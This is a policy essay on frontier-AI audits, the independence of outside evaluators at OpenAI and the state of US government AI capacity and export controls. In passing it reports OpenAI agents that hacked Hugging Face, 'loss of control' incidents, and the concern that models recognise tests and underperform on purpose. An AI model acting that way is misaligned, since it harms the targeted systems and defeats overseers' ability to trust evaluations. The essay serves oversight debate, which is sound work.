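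### AVERI and its interest in audits

Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 to make independent audits of frontier labs normal practice. MINT Research calls the auditing paper AVERI's founding framework. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in the labs, and some of the AI company employees who donate to AVERI probably do too. These donors could lose money if an audit delayed a product, which makes their gifts a stronger sign of sincerity but also creates a conflict of interest that AVERI should manage openly.

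AVERI has a more direct interest in the success of audits. Its purpose is to promote them, so it has little reason to conclude that they do not work. Several of Brundage's 47 co-authors are in a similar position. Some work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models. Others work for UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, or the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes account of audits. Three of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November employ co-authors.

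These interests don't make the argument wrong, since the people who know most about assessing AI usually do it for a living. The co-authors also include Dean Ball, whose rival plan for private governance differs from Brundage's on what should be compulsory. Still, the paper's most optimistic claims, such as its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, need the most caution. As a safeguard, Brundage and his colleagues propose funding independent analysis of the quality of audits and auditors and publishing the results.

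### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Outside assessment has deepened since the paper appeared. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such assessment mainly as evaluations of frontier models that could confirm the company's claims. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators into the company itself, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI announced in November cover much less than he pledged.

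| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, on an agreed scope |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of another assessment was still open |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
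| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research set out its questions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can see training data, code and unfinished versions of models. But it may talk only to employees OpenAI selected, and must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. METR may set its own priorities within the one training run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.

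Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms for an audit. Transluce staff can read the raw text in which models reason before they answer, as well as safety case documents and records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential material from the report. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

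That ban on publication removes much of the value for outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased model, so findings about the riskiest kind of system will go to the board, while the public will learn only about products already on sale. Mowshowitz also complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The pilots have some of the depth of AAL-2, since they cover safety cases and unreleased models, but the narrow scope of AAL-1.

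OpenAI calls this a first phase and says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

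On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a sharper complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Others quoted feared that Apollo might not reach a definitive result. The pledge therefore remains unmet, but the evaluators won a useful concession. Apollo can explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affected its conclusions, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers can draw adverse inferences from those limits and refusals.

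### Who pays the auditor

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, objects in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors who compete for labs' business will compete to be lenient. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one withheld the top rating, the bank went to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government certification, but refusing the business would have lost them market share at once, while any penalty for leniency would come a decade or so later and would not threaten their survival.

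Scholl was attacking a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom, but his argument applies equally to Ball's similar plan, which relies on the threat of revoking a lax body's licence. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier lab, the threat to close one will be just as hard to believe.

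Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They write that paying auditors regardless of the result is not enough to fix this, because an auditor still wants the next contract. They would limit auditors' dependence on any one client, make them disclose their interests and impose waiting periods on people who move between labs and auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audit. A body modelled on the US accounting regulator would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

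Limiting how much an auditor depends on one client is hard when it has few clients. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier labs paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues say that a higher limit might be necessary, and they called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

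Transluce has accepted no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from the use of computing power, devices and office space. But it still depends on OpenAI's goodwill, because it hopes for broader access in a second assessment in 2027, which only OpenAI can grant. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

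Assigning auditors at random would deal with both kinds of dependence. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make auditors better, but an oversight body could keep auditors competing on accuracy by giving more work to those whose earlier findings had held up. The body would need enough expertise to judge the auditors, and participation would have to be mandatory for labs.

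### Findings without power to compel

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In the OpenAI pilots, for example, Transluce can raise disputes about access with executives and the board's committee, but its published terms don't require OpenAI to fix the problems it finds.

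Labs fix some problems voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States that led companies to correct faults before release. These cases are encouraging evidence that labs will make quick repairs, but much weaker evidence that they would act on a finding that delayed them by months.

The paper mostly agrees with Bogen, since it says that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. For incentives it looks to government purchasing and insurance, as Brundage did in 2025. Only the law could compel a lab that ignored both. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development would do this, and the courts could too. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand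 over documents and change its conduct, which no embedded evaluator can do.

A September paper that Bogen co-wrote also warns that companies may capture the system, and that strict rules can become "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors. The cost of audits seems a minor problem for frontier labs, since even several million dollars a year is a small part of their budgets, but it would matter if lawmakers extended the same audits to small firms. Her warning that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophe and may overlook civil rights is harder to answer. Brundage and his co-authors go beyond catastrophe by including self-harm and emotional dependence, but none of their four categories is devoted to discrimination.

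### How little tests predict

Even honest, well-paid and powerful auditors could draw the wrong conclusion from their tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises the same concern as Brundage, that tests timed to a release miss earlier harm inside the company and show little about the company's procedures. It also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test may not continue afterwards.

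The auditing paper already addresses the complaints about timing and procedures, because its audits would cover internal models, look at the whole company and continue after release. It only partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests. At AAL-2, auditors would examine a model's internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but nobody has shown that this works reliably. Brundage and colleagues accept that weaknesses in the best alignment methods could go unnoticed even at AAL-3, so a lab's model could still be dangerous after auditors had confirmed that the lab did everything it promised.

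An audit can measure S, the safeguards a lab has, with more confidence at each higher level. It cannot determine R, the safeguards a given capability requires, because that depends on scientific knowledge that neither the lab nor the auditor may have. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet. The gap between measuring safeguards and knowing which are required is smallest for the theft of weights, because penetration testers have long experience of how thieves work and can attempt the theft themselves. It is largest for loss of control, where a test is least like the event it is meant to predict.

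## What government capacity means and what exists

Government capacity is the staff, money, access and legal powers a state has to read a report on a frontier lab, judge it and act on it. Audits and fines both depend on this capacity. In December 2024 Brundage asked for a "dramatic improvement" in it within a year, and the only measure he named was the number of AI engineers and scientists with security clearances. In essays from late 2024 he also asked for more money for the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and for a large partnership between government and industry to build secure chips and data centres.

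### What each proposal was for

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, that tested frontier models and wrote guidance on testing. In his farewell post, Brundage wanted Congress to fund it well so that the government could think more clearly about AI policy. The institute could not stop a release, but it could give officials an assessment independent of the company selling the model, so that they would not have to trust the lab or guess.

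BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that licenses and polices exports of sensitive technology, including the chips that train and run AI. Brundage called it "severely understaffed and underfunded" and wanted someone in government to have some idea where advanced chips went after export. He and his co-authors had argued in an earlier paper that chips are easier to govern than software, data or talent. Large numbers of chips are easy to detect because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Sellers can refuse a buyer, inspectors can count chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. These advantages are only useful if someone checks where the chips end up.

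The case for cleared engineers is that they can combine knowledge of threats with knowledge of a lab's systems. An intelligence analyst may learn that a foreign agency is trying to break into a lab but not know which of the lab's systems matter. An engineer would know that, but needs a clearance to be told about the threat. Vetting takes time, so a government that starts hiring after a crisis will get its experts late.

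The partnership on chips and data centres would pay for security that labs have little reason to buy alone. A design the state helped pay for could also suit its own classified work.

Brundage thought there was too little time to set up entirely new institutions, so he looked for steps that officials could take under existing law. Three of his four proposals expand agencies or a workforce that already existed. The fourth, the partnership, does not, and it is probably the slowest.

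### Control of weights as a condition of governing

Brundage put security first because he thought nobody could govern AI without controlling its weights. "It's that simple," he wrote. A government governs a model through whoever runs it, by requiring tests, ordering safeguards or demanding that the company withdraw it. Someone who copies the weights escapes the safeguards on the company's servers and can retrain the model to remove the rest. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place. No court can recall a copy that a foreign state holds, so the government's rules still bind the company but not the thief, who has the same capability.

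This is hard to dispute for one company's best model, but it goes too far as a claim about AI in general, partly because of things Brundage himself has written. He thinks nobody will monopolise superhuman AI, and a state that can build its own model does not need to steal one. Some companies also publish their weights. In those cases governments can still use chip controls, laws against misuse and better defences. Chips matter even after a theft, since running thousands of copies of a stolen model takes a lot of hardware. Controlling weights therefore gains time, mostly in the months when one lab is ahead.

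It is also not enough by itself. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so while the company still had its weights.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He gives no proof, but the comparison is still useful because federal testers see a model on terms the lab agrees to, while a thief has the complete weights. The US government mainly lacks legal power here. Even if it hired many more engineers, it couldn't make a lab secure its weights before training the next model, which Wiblin wants Congress to require.

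### Gaps in February 2025

Two months after his December essay, Brundage published *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, which lists problems he hoped others would take up. Several are gaps in government capacity.

Brundage suspected that the biggest bottleneck might be getting people to feel how serious the situation was. He regularly talked with people in civil society, journalism and what he called "the deep state", and judged that most were still far from feeling this. Money does not fix the problem directly. He suggested demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, clearer ways of showing trends, documentaries and well-informed science fiction.

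He also thought that society lacked the technical systems, norms and legal clarity to govern AI agents, and asked what the equivalents of stop lights and railway tracks would be. He considered personhood credentials essential. These would let people prove online that they are human without revealing their identity, and delegate authority to an agent. Liability for major incidents was also unresolved. Legislators had argued about it in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed, and then dropped it. Many states were proposing their own solutions, and Brundage called the result a mess that might push Congress to act.

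Without federal action in the US, he regarded the EU's rules as the most serious effort at AI governance anywhere, and he worried that American pressure would severely weaken them. He suggested a deal in which a company could meet its European duties by complying with a private standard backed by the United States. The US government would have had to judge whether a standard was any good, which again takes expertise.

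Twenty-one months later, there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether the booking is correct will pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way, so they have to examine every step.

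### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute started reasonably well. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, and by the end of that year it had published the results of tests it ran with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

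CAISI lost two directors in about three months in 2026. The government hired the first in April, and senior officials fired him within days. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that this left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. It still had none in November.

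Ball wrote in June that CAISI's staff had also reportedly been under a stop-work order during the "post-Mythos" crisis and could not even communicate with other agencies. The crisis followed Anthropic's Mythos showing how good AI had become at finding flaws in software, and the government most needed people who understood such a model in those weeks. The order's exact terms and length are uncertain.

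CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to AP. If the centre spent all of it on audits, it could pay for 17 to 33 of the lightest kind, or two or three years of the kind that could uncover deception at a single lab, based on cost estimates by Brundage and his co-authors.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This is a larger loss than the turnover at the top. When test results are available only to certain officials, other governments, customers and rival labs can't use the results and critics can't check them.

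Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June. A statute would make the centre harder for a later administration to abolish or redirect. The authorisation would only permit spending, so appropriators would still have to provide the money.

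### The June order and the Super Intelligence Force

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, federal agencies are to develop a framework under which developers can let the government examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly states that this is not mandatory licensing or approval, so on paper the government gained access but no new power to refuse a release.

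In October Trump put new people in charge. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) dates the announcement to the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general, and NIST's *Super intelligence*, a web page that the agency created in 2017 and updated the day after that meeting, now covers its AI work under that name. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force has four leaders and reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles:

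- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump also named as AI czar
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

None of the four runs the Commerce Department, which contains both CAISI and BIS. But between them, Clayton and Kupor have influence over security clearances and federal hiring, so the force could greatly improve the one measure of capacity that Brundage named. Its stated task is to coordinate the government so that America keeps its lead in AI, and it is unclear whether it will use that influence to hire testers.

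CAISI has moved closer to the White House and changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that a direct line to the president will bring the centre attention and money. Judging by its 2026 record, it is short of both. The critics' worry is more serious while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders could not tell whether anyone had changed a finding.

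Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice made a related objection to Clayton and Michael's appointments, arguing that they turn model safety into a national security matter, decided in secret and at the executive's discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Clearances raise the same problem, because cleared staff can learn more than uncleared staff but tell the public less. Brundage's proposal would therefore add to the government's knowledge without adding much to the public evidence he also wants.

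Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testers are for if labs hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a lab can end an outside evaluator's access, as AP's reporter notes. But government testers also currently need the lab's consent, and the September 2026 accord did not change that. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

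### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, or roughly $80 million. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software that other evaluators can use to test models. It worked with the American institute on the 2024 tests and with Anthropic on the trial of secure enclaves.

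The British institute is not a regulator and cannot force a lab to hand over a model, and most frontier labs are American. It gets access anyway, which is evidence that money and skilled staff count for a lot even without legal powers, since labs can benefit from a competent tester. But this evidence comes only from cases where the lab was willing. A lab that expected a damaging result could refuse, and British officials could do nothing except say so in public.

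### The Bureau of Industry and Security

Brundage's request for money has come closest to success at BIS. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the administration asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, a 91.5% increase from about $235 million. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* gives the enforcement share. The table's figures for agents and officers come from *More Guards, No Guides* and from RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News.

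| BIS | Before | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | About $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Special agents | Fewer than 200 | 290 more |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | More than 65 |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bill would provide $414.2 million, about 92% of the request. Congress had not approved the new agents by late November.

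Officers abroad matter most for Brundage's question about where chips go, because they visit buyers to check whether goods are where the exporter said they would be. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers stationed at embassies did about 88% of them, or around 65 each if there were 25 officers. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to chips.

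A hypothetical example shows how having more officers would help. Suppose smugglers divert 2% of a very large number of shipments, and officers check n shipments at random. The chance of finding at least one diversion is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 64% with 50 checks and about 95% with 150. Real officers improve their odds by following leads, but smugglers also prepare for visits, and finding one site does not reveal the others.

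The penalties that BIS cites as success are weaker evidence than they appear. They rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but administrative penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, and $95 million of that came from a single case against Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips. Indictments and arrests rose 45%, from 112 to 162. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

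The bureau has also lost some capacity to departures and reassignments. RedState cites former officials who estimated that up to 50 skilled employees left Commerce in 18 months, including specialists in semiconductors and export enforcement. According to The Atlantic's sources, BIS agents were assigned to guard the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at his homes and on his private jet, usually three or four at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. Three or four out of fewer than 200 is around 2%, so the departures are the larger problem.

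The budget request includes no money for faster licences or better guidance to exporters. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) likewise finds that fines have gone up while government training for companies has slowed. Honest exporters who do not understand the rules will break some of them, adding to the caseload of investigators who are already overstretched.

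More money would not have fixed the bureau's most prominent failure, its handling of Megaspeed. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, of helping China obtain restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times account in which Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says that it followed proper procedure and that its investigation began in 2024, but it did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms, until 23 November 2026. The Treasury, State and other departments had already supported the listing, but the decision was Commerce's.

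Export policy loosened while enforcement grew. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November showed that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, accounted for 225,000 of them. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted sales of the model concerned. Brundage wanted BIS to be able to count chips after export, but a bureau could be excellent at that and still carry out a bad policy on who may buy them.

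### Cleared engineers and secure hardware

Progress on hiring AI staff with security clearances is much harder to track than progress on budgets, and the evidence is discouraging. In June 2026 Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience at the frontier of AI. The existing plans are for specialists in particular agencies. BIS asked for 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses in criminal cases. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the BRIDGE AI Act, which would set up a pilot programme to bring AI experts from universities, national laboratories and companies into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend federal networks. These are sensible steps, but they were still proposals when Brundage's deadline for a dramatic improvement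 passed.

Outside experts can't easily fill this gap. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, argues that private testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. Clearing more testers would help with the lack of clearances but make those testers less free to publish.

Federal policy on secure chips and data centres has favoured speed. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* highlights a July 2025 order that speeds up data centre permits and another on exporting American AI technology to allies. Neither is the security programme Brundage had in mind. The site also promotes the Genesis Mission, in which 15 federal agencies work with industry and the national laboratories on AI for science, which suggests that a partnership on the scale he wanted is possible when a president asks for one. Part of the security work has fallen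 to Nvidia. After its own scandal in November, the company announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to verify the location of its chips. This would help against smuggling but would do little to prevent the theft of model weights.

### Expertise before power

Ball's essay of June 2026 makes the strongest case that government power without expertise does harm. He argued that the voluntary programme had become compulsory in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seemed to be going only to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Labs could not find out what they had to do to get a general release approved, because officials did not know either. Ball expected officials to keep refusing general releases until they had a standard that reassured them. He doubted they could write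 a good one soon, and thought that even one published the next day might be out of date by September.

A simple calculation supports Brundage's explanation of why officials would refuse to allow releases. Suppose an official suffers a loss of 100 for allowing the release of a dangerous model and 5 for delaying a safe one. Allowing the release is then the better choice only if the chance of danger is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. If one model in ten is dangerous and the official can't tell which, the official will delay them all. But if testers working under the same law become skilled enough to catch 80% of dangerous models without failing any safe ones, a model that passes has a 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, chance of being dangerous, and the official can allow its release.

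Ball also thinks refusals do more harm than officials realise. Labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay loses them revenue. Builders of data centres have counted on selling to the whole world. A lab improves its safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use its models, which it cannot do if only a hundred companies have access. He thinks bad outcomes are more likely if only those who are already powerful, including the federal government, can use the most powerful models.

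He has an interest here, since he works at OpenAI and was describing limits on one of its products, though he wrote that the views were not the company's. His account is fair to the administration in that he accepts that the catastrophic risks are real, blames earlier advisers for playing them down, and regrets not opposing those advisers more forcefully when he was in government. He argues that people matter most, followed by a public standard for them to apply, so he would presumably see giving the present staff more legal power as a step backwards.

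Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make review compulsory and assign it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take another 30. A lab would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Choosing the NSA gets around the shortage of cleared staff, because everyone who works there already has a clearance. Ball's doubt about experience with frontier models may apply there too, though.

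Under the bill, if the government does not finish its review within sixty days, the lab may release the model anyway. This protects companies from the endless refusals that Ball described, though sixty days is still a long wait for a lab. It also means that an agency with too few testers to meet the deadline would lose its power by default.

### Preparing without knowing the danger

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends AI policies that lawmakers can adopt without first settling how dangerous AI is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog from around August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues start from the AI company employees' call for governments to pace frontier development. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they point out that a government that hasn't prepared won't have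 the choice. Their proposals concern automated AI research, and each has to be cheap or useful even if the danger never arrives. They also reject any new regulator that somebody could easily misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

State capacity, one of their seven areas, means the government's ability to understand automated research and respond to it. They put transparency first because much of what the government would need to understand is inside the labs. They want companies to publish what drives AI progress, how well AI does particular research tasks and how far the companies have automated their own work. They oppose making those disclosures compulsory, but would legally require each lab to disclose information about risk: how it manages automated research, what incidents it has had, how whistleblowers are protected, and the rules its models are trained to follow.

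Under the FRONTIER Act, labs would regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Commerce would need staff who could read these reports and tell which ones called for action. Fist and colleagues would start with a modest legal power to demand information, which is of little use without people to interpret the answers. Their approach suits a government that is uncertain, but it prepares the state to slow AI down while leaving the hardest decision, who would give the order, for later.

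Others argue that government has to adopt AI itself before it can oversee anyone else. As the tools improve, agencies that process reports by hand will fall further behind companies whose AI systems do the work in minutes. BIS is an obvious candidate, since software could search export records for suspicious patterns and direct its few officers to the right sites. A government that delays may also have to adopt AI in a hurry during a crisis, with less time for testing and less bargaining power over suppliers. Those who hold this view see slow purchasing rules, old computer systems and uncompetitive salaries as the main obstacles, so they call for money, staff and fewer legal restrictions on the agencies.

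The argument that adopting AI would make agencies more efficient is sound, but it is weaker on what should come first. An agency that relies on a lab's models to supervise that lab has a new conflict of interest, and it needs independent testers to manage that conflict before it buys anything. Adoption also would not have helped CAISI in the spring of 2026, when the problem was reportedly an order to stop work.

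That points to political will, which money, people and powers all depend on. A former Commerce official quoted by RedState complained of an "inexplicable refusal to use the tools at their disposal for national security". Commerce had the legal power to list Megaspeed, and investigators were working on the case. Brundage had written in his farewell post that for some policies "awareness or political will are all that is missing", and gave the funding of these two agencies as his example. Congress can make inaction more embarrassing, and Senate Democrats have promised to investigate the administration's handling of Nvidia once they take control in January. Commerce's inspector general also opened a review of the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

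## Whether readiness can be measured

The closest Brundage has come to publishing a test of readiness is an essay from December 2024. He wrote that by the end of 2025, "if not earlier", the world needed comprehensive AI regulation in the US, a dramatic improvement in government capacity, dramatic improvements in safety culture and processes at companies, and significant progress in international dialogue on rules for military AI. Because the list ended with "and much more", meeting all four demands would not have been enough for readiness, though missing them should count against a claim to be on track.

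Brundage did not say how much improvement would count as "dramatic". The one measure he suggested, the number of AI engineers and scientists with security clearances, has no published count. Anyone scoring the list has to choose an observable proxy for each demand.

### Scoring the list

The indicators below are all simple to check. The indicator for companies is the best overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes twice a year.

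| Demand | Indicator | End of 2025 | December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive US regulation | A federal law with safety rules for frontier labs | None | None, though bills are pending | No |
| Far greater government capacity | CAISI's annual budget | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Far better safety culture and processes | Best overall grade in the AI Safety Index | C+ | C+ (July) | No |
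| Progress in dialogue on military AI | States that endorsed the latest summit declaration on the subject | About 60 | 35 | No, and worse |

Brundage's deadline passed with none of the demands met, and a year later nothing had improved. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he came to the same view on regulation, writing that the US was "running well behind on that goal" after losing valuable time in 2025.

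Another observer could reasonably have chosen different indicators.

| Demand | Replacement indicator | End of 2025 | December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive US regulation | Whether the federal government has held back a model | No | Yes, several times | Partly |
| Far greater government capacity | Arrangements for federal testers to see models before release | Voluntary agreements with two labs, both from 2024 | A presidential order for a national framework, also voluntary | Partly |
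| Far better safety culture and processes | Frontier labs that have paused development over safety | None known | At least two | Partly |
| Progress in dialogue on military AI | Whether both the US and China endorsed the latest declaration | No, only the US | No, neither | No |

Three of the four verdicts change. The two tables differ on regulation because the government acted without a law. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the government had no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for deciding when to. In June the government held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", and calls the result a licensing regime.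 This is a form of control, but without published rules it is hardly the comprehensive regulation Brundage asked for.

Judgments of companies' readiness are even less stable. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026, which no frontier lab was known to have done before. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative. A lab's actions are better evidence than its promises, but its promises are a better guide to what it will do when the next pause is harder to make.

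Both tables show the same result for the deadline, the end of 2025, when Brundage's demands were unmet on all eight indicators. The choice of indicator therefore affects only the assessment of 2026. Anyone who wants a future assessment to be credible should name the indicator and the passing score in advance, because picking them afterwards allows almost any result.

### Talks on military AI

The main series of intergovernmental meetings on this subject is the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. It met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In Seoul, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, backed a non-binding "blueprint for action". In A Coruña, according to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, including human responsibility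 for weapons that use AI and clear chains of command. The United States and China declined to sign.

A stricter text attracts fewer signatures, so a drop in their number is not always a step backwards. This argument would be more convincing if the principles had been binding, or if either of the two leading AI powers had accepted them.

Signatures also don't reflect direct contact between governments, which may achieve more. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a month before Brundage's essay, so the agreement is part of the baseline from which he wanted progress. Confidential talks are even harder to score because outsiders may not learn of them until years later.

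A count of meetings about AI governance in general would give a much more favorable assessment, though these meetings are not about weapons. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes growing participation at the 2025 Paris and 2026 Delhi summits, with hosts already named up to 2028, and a new Global Dialogue at the United Nations. The summit series still depends on an improvised secretariat and on each host's preferred agenda.

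Military use of AI has gone ahead of any agreed rules. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Reporters asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Rules for military AI would be hard to enforce if even the supplier cannot find out what its model did.

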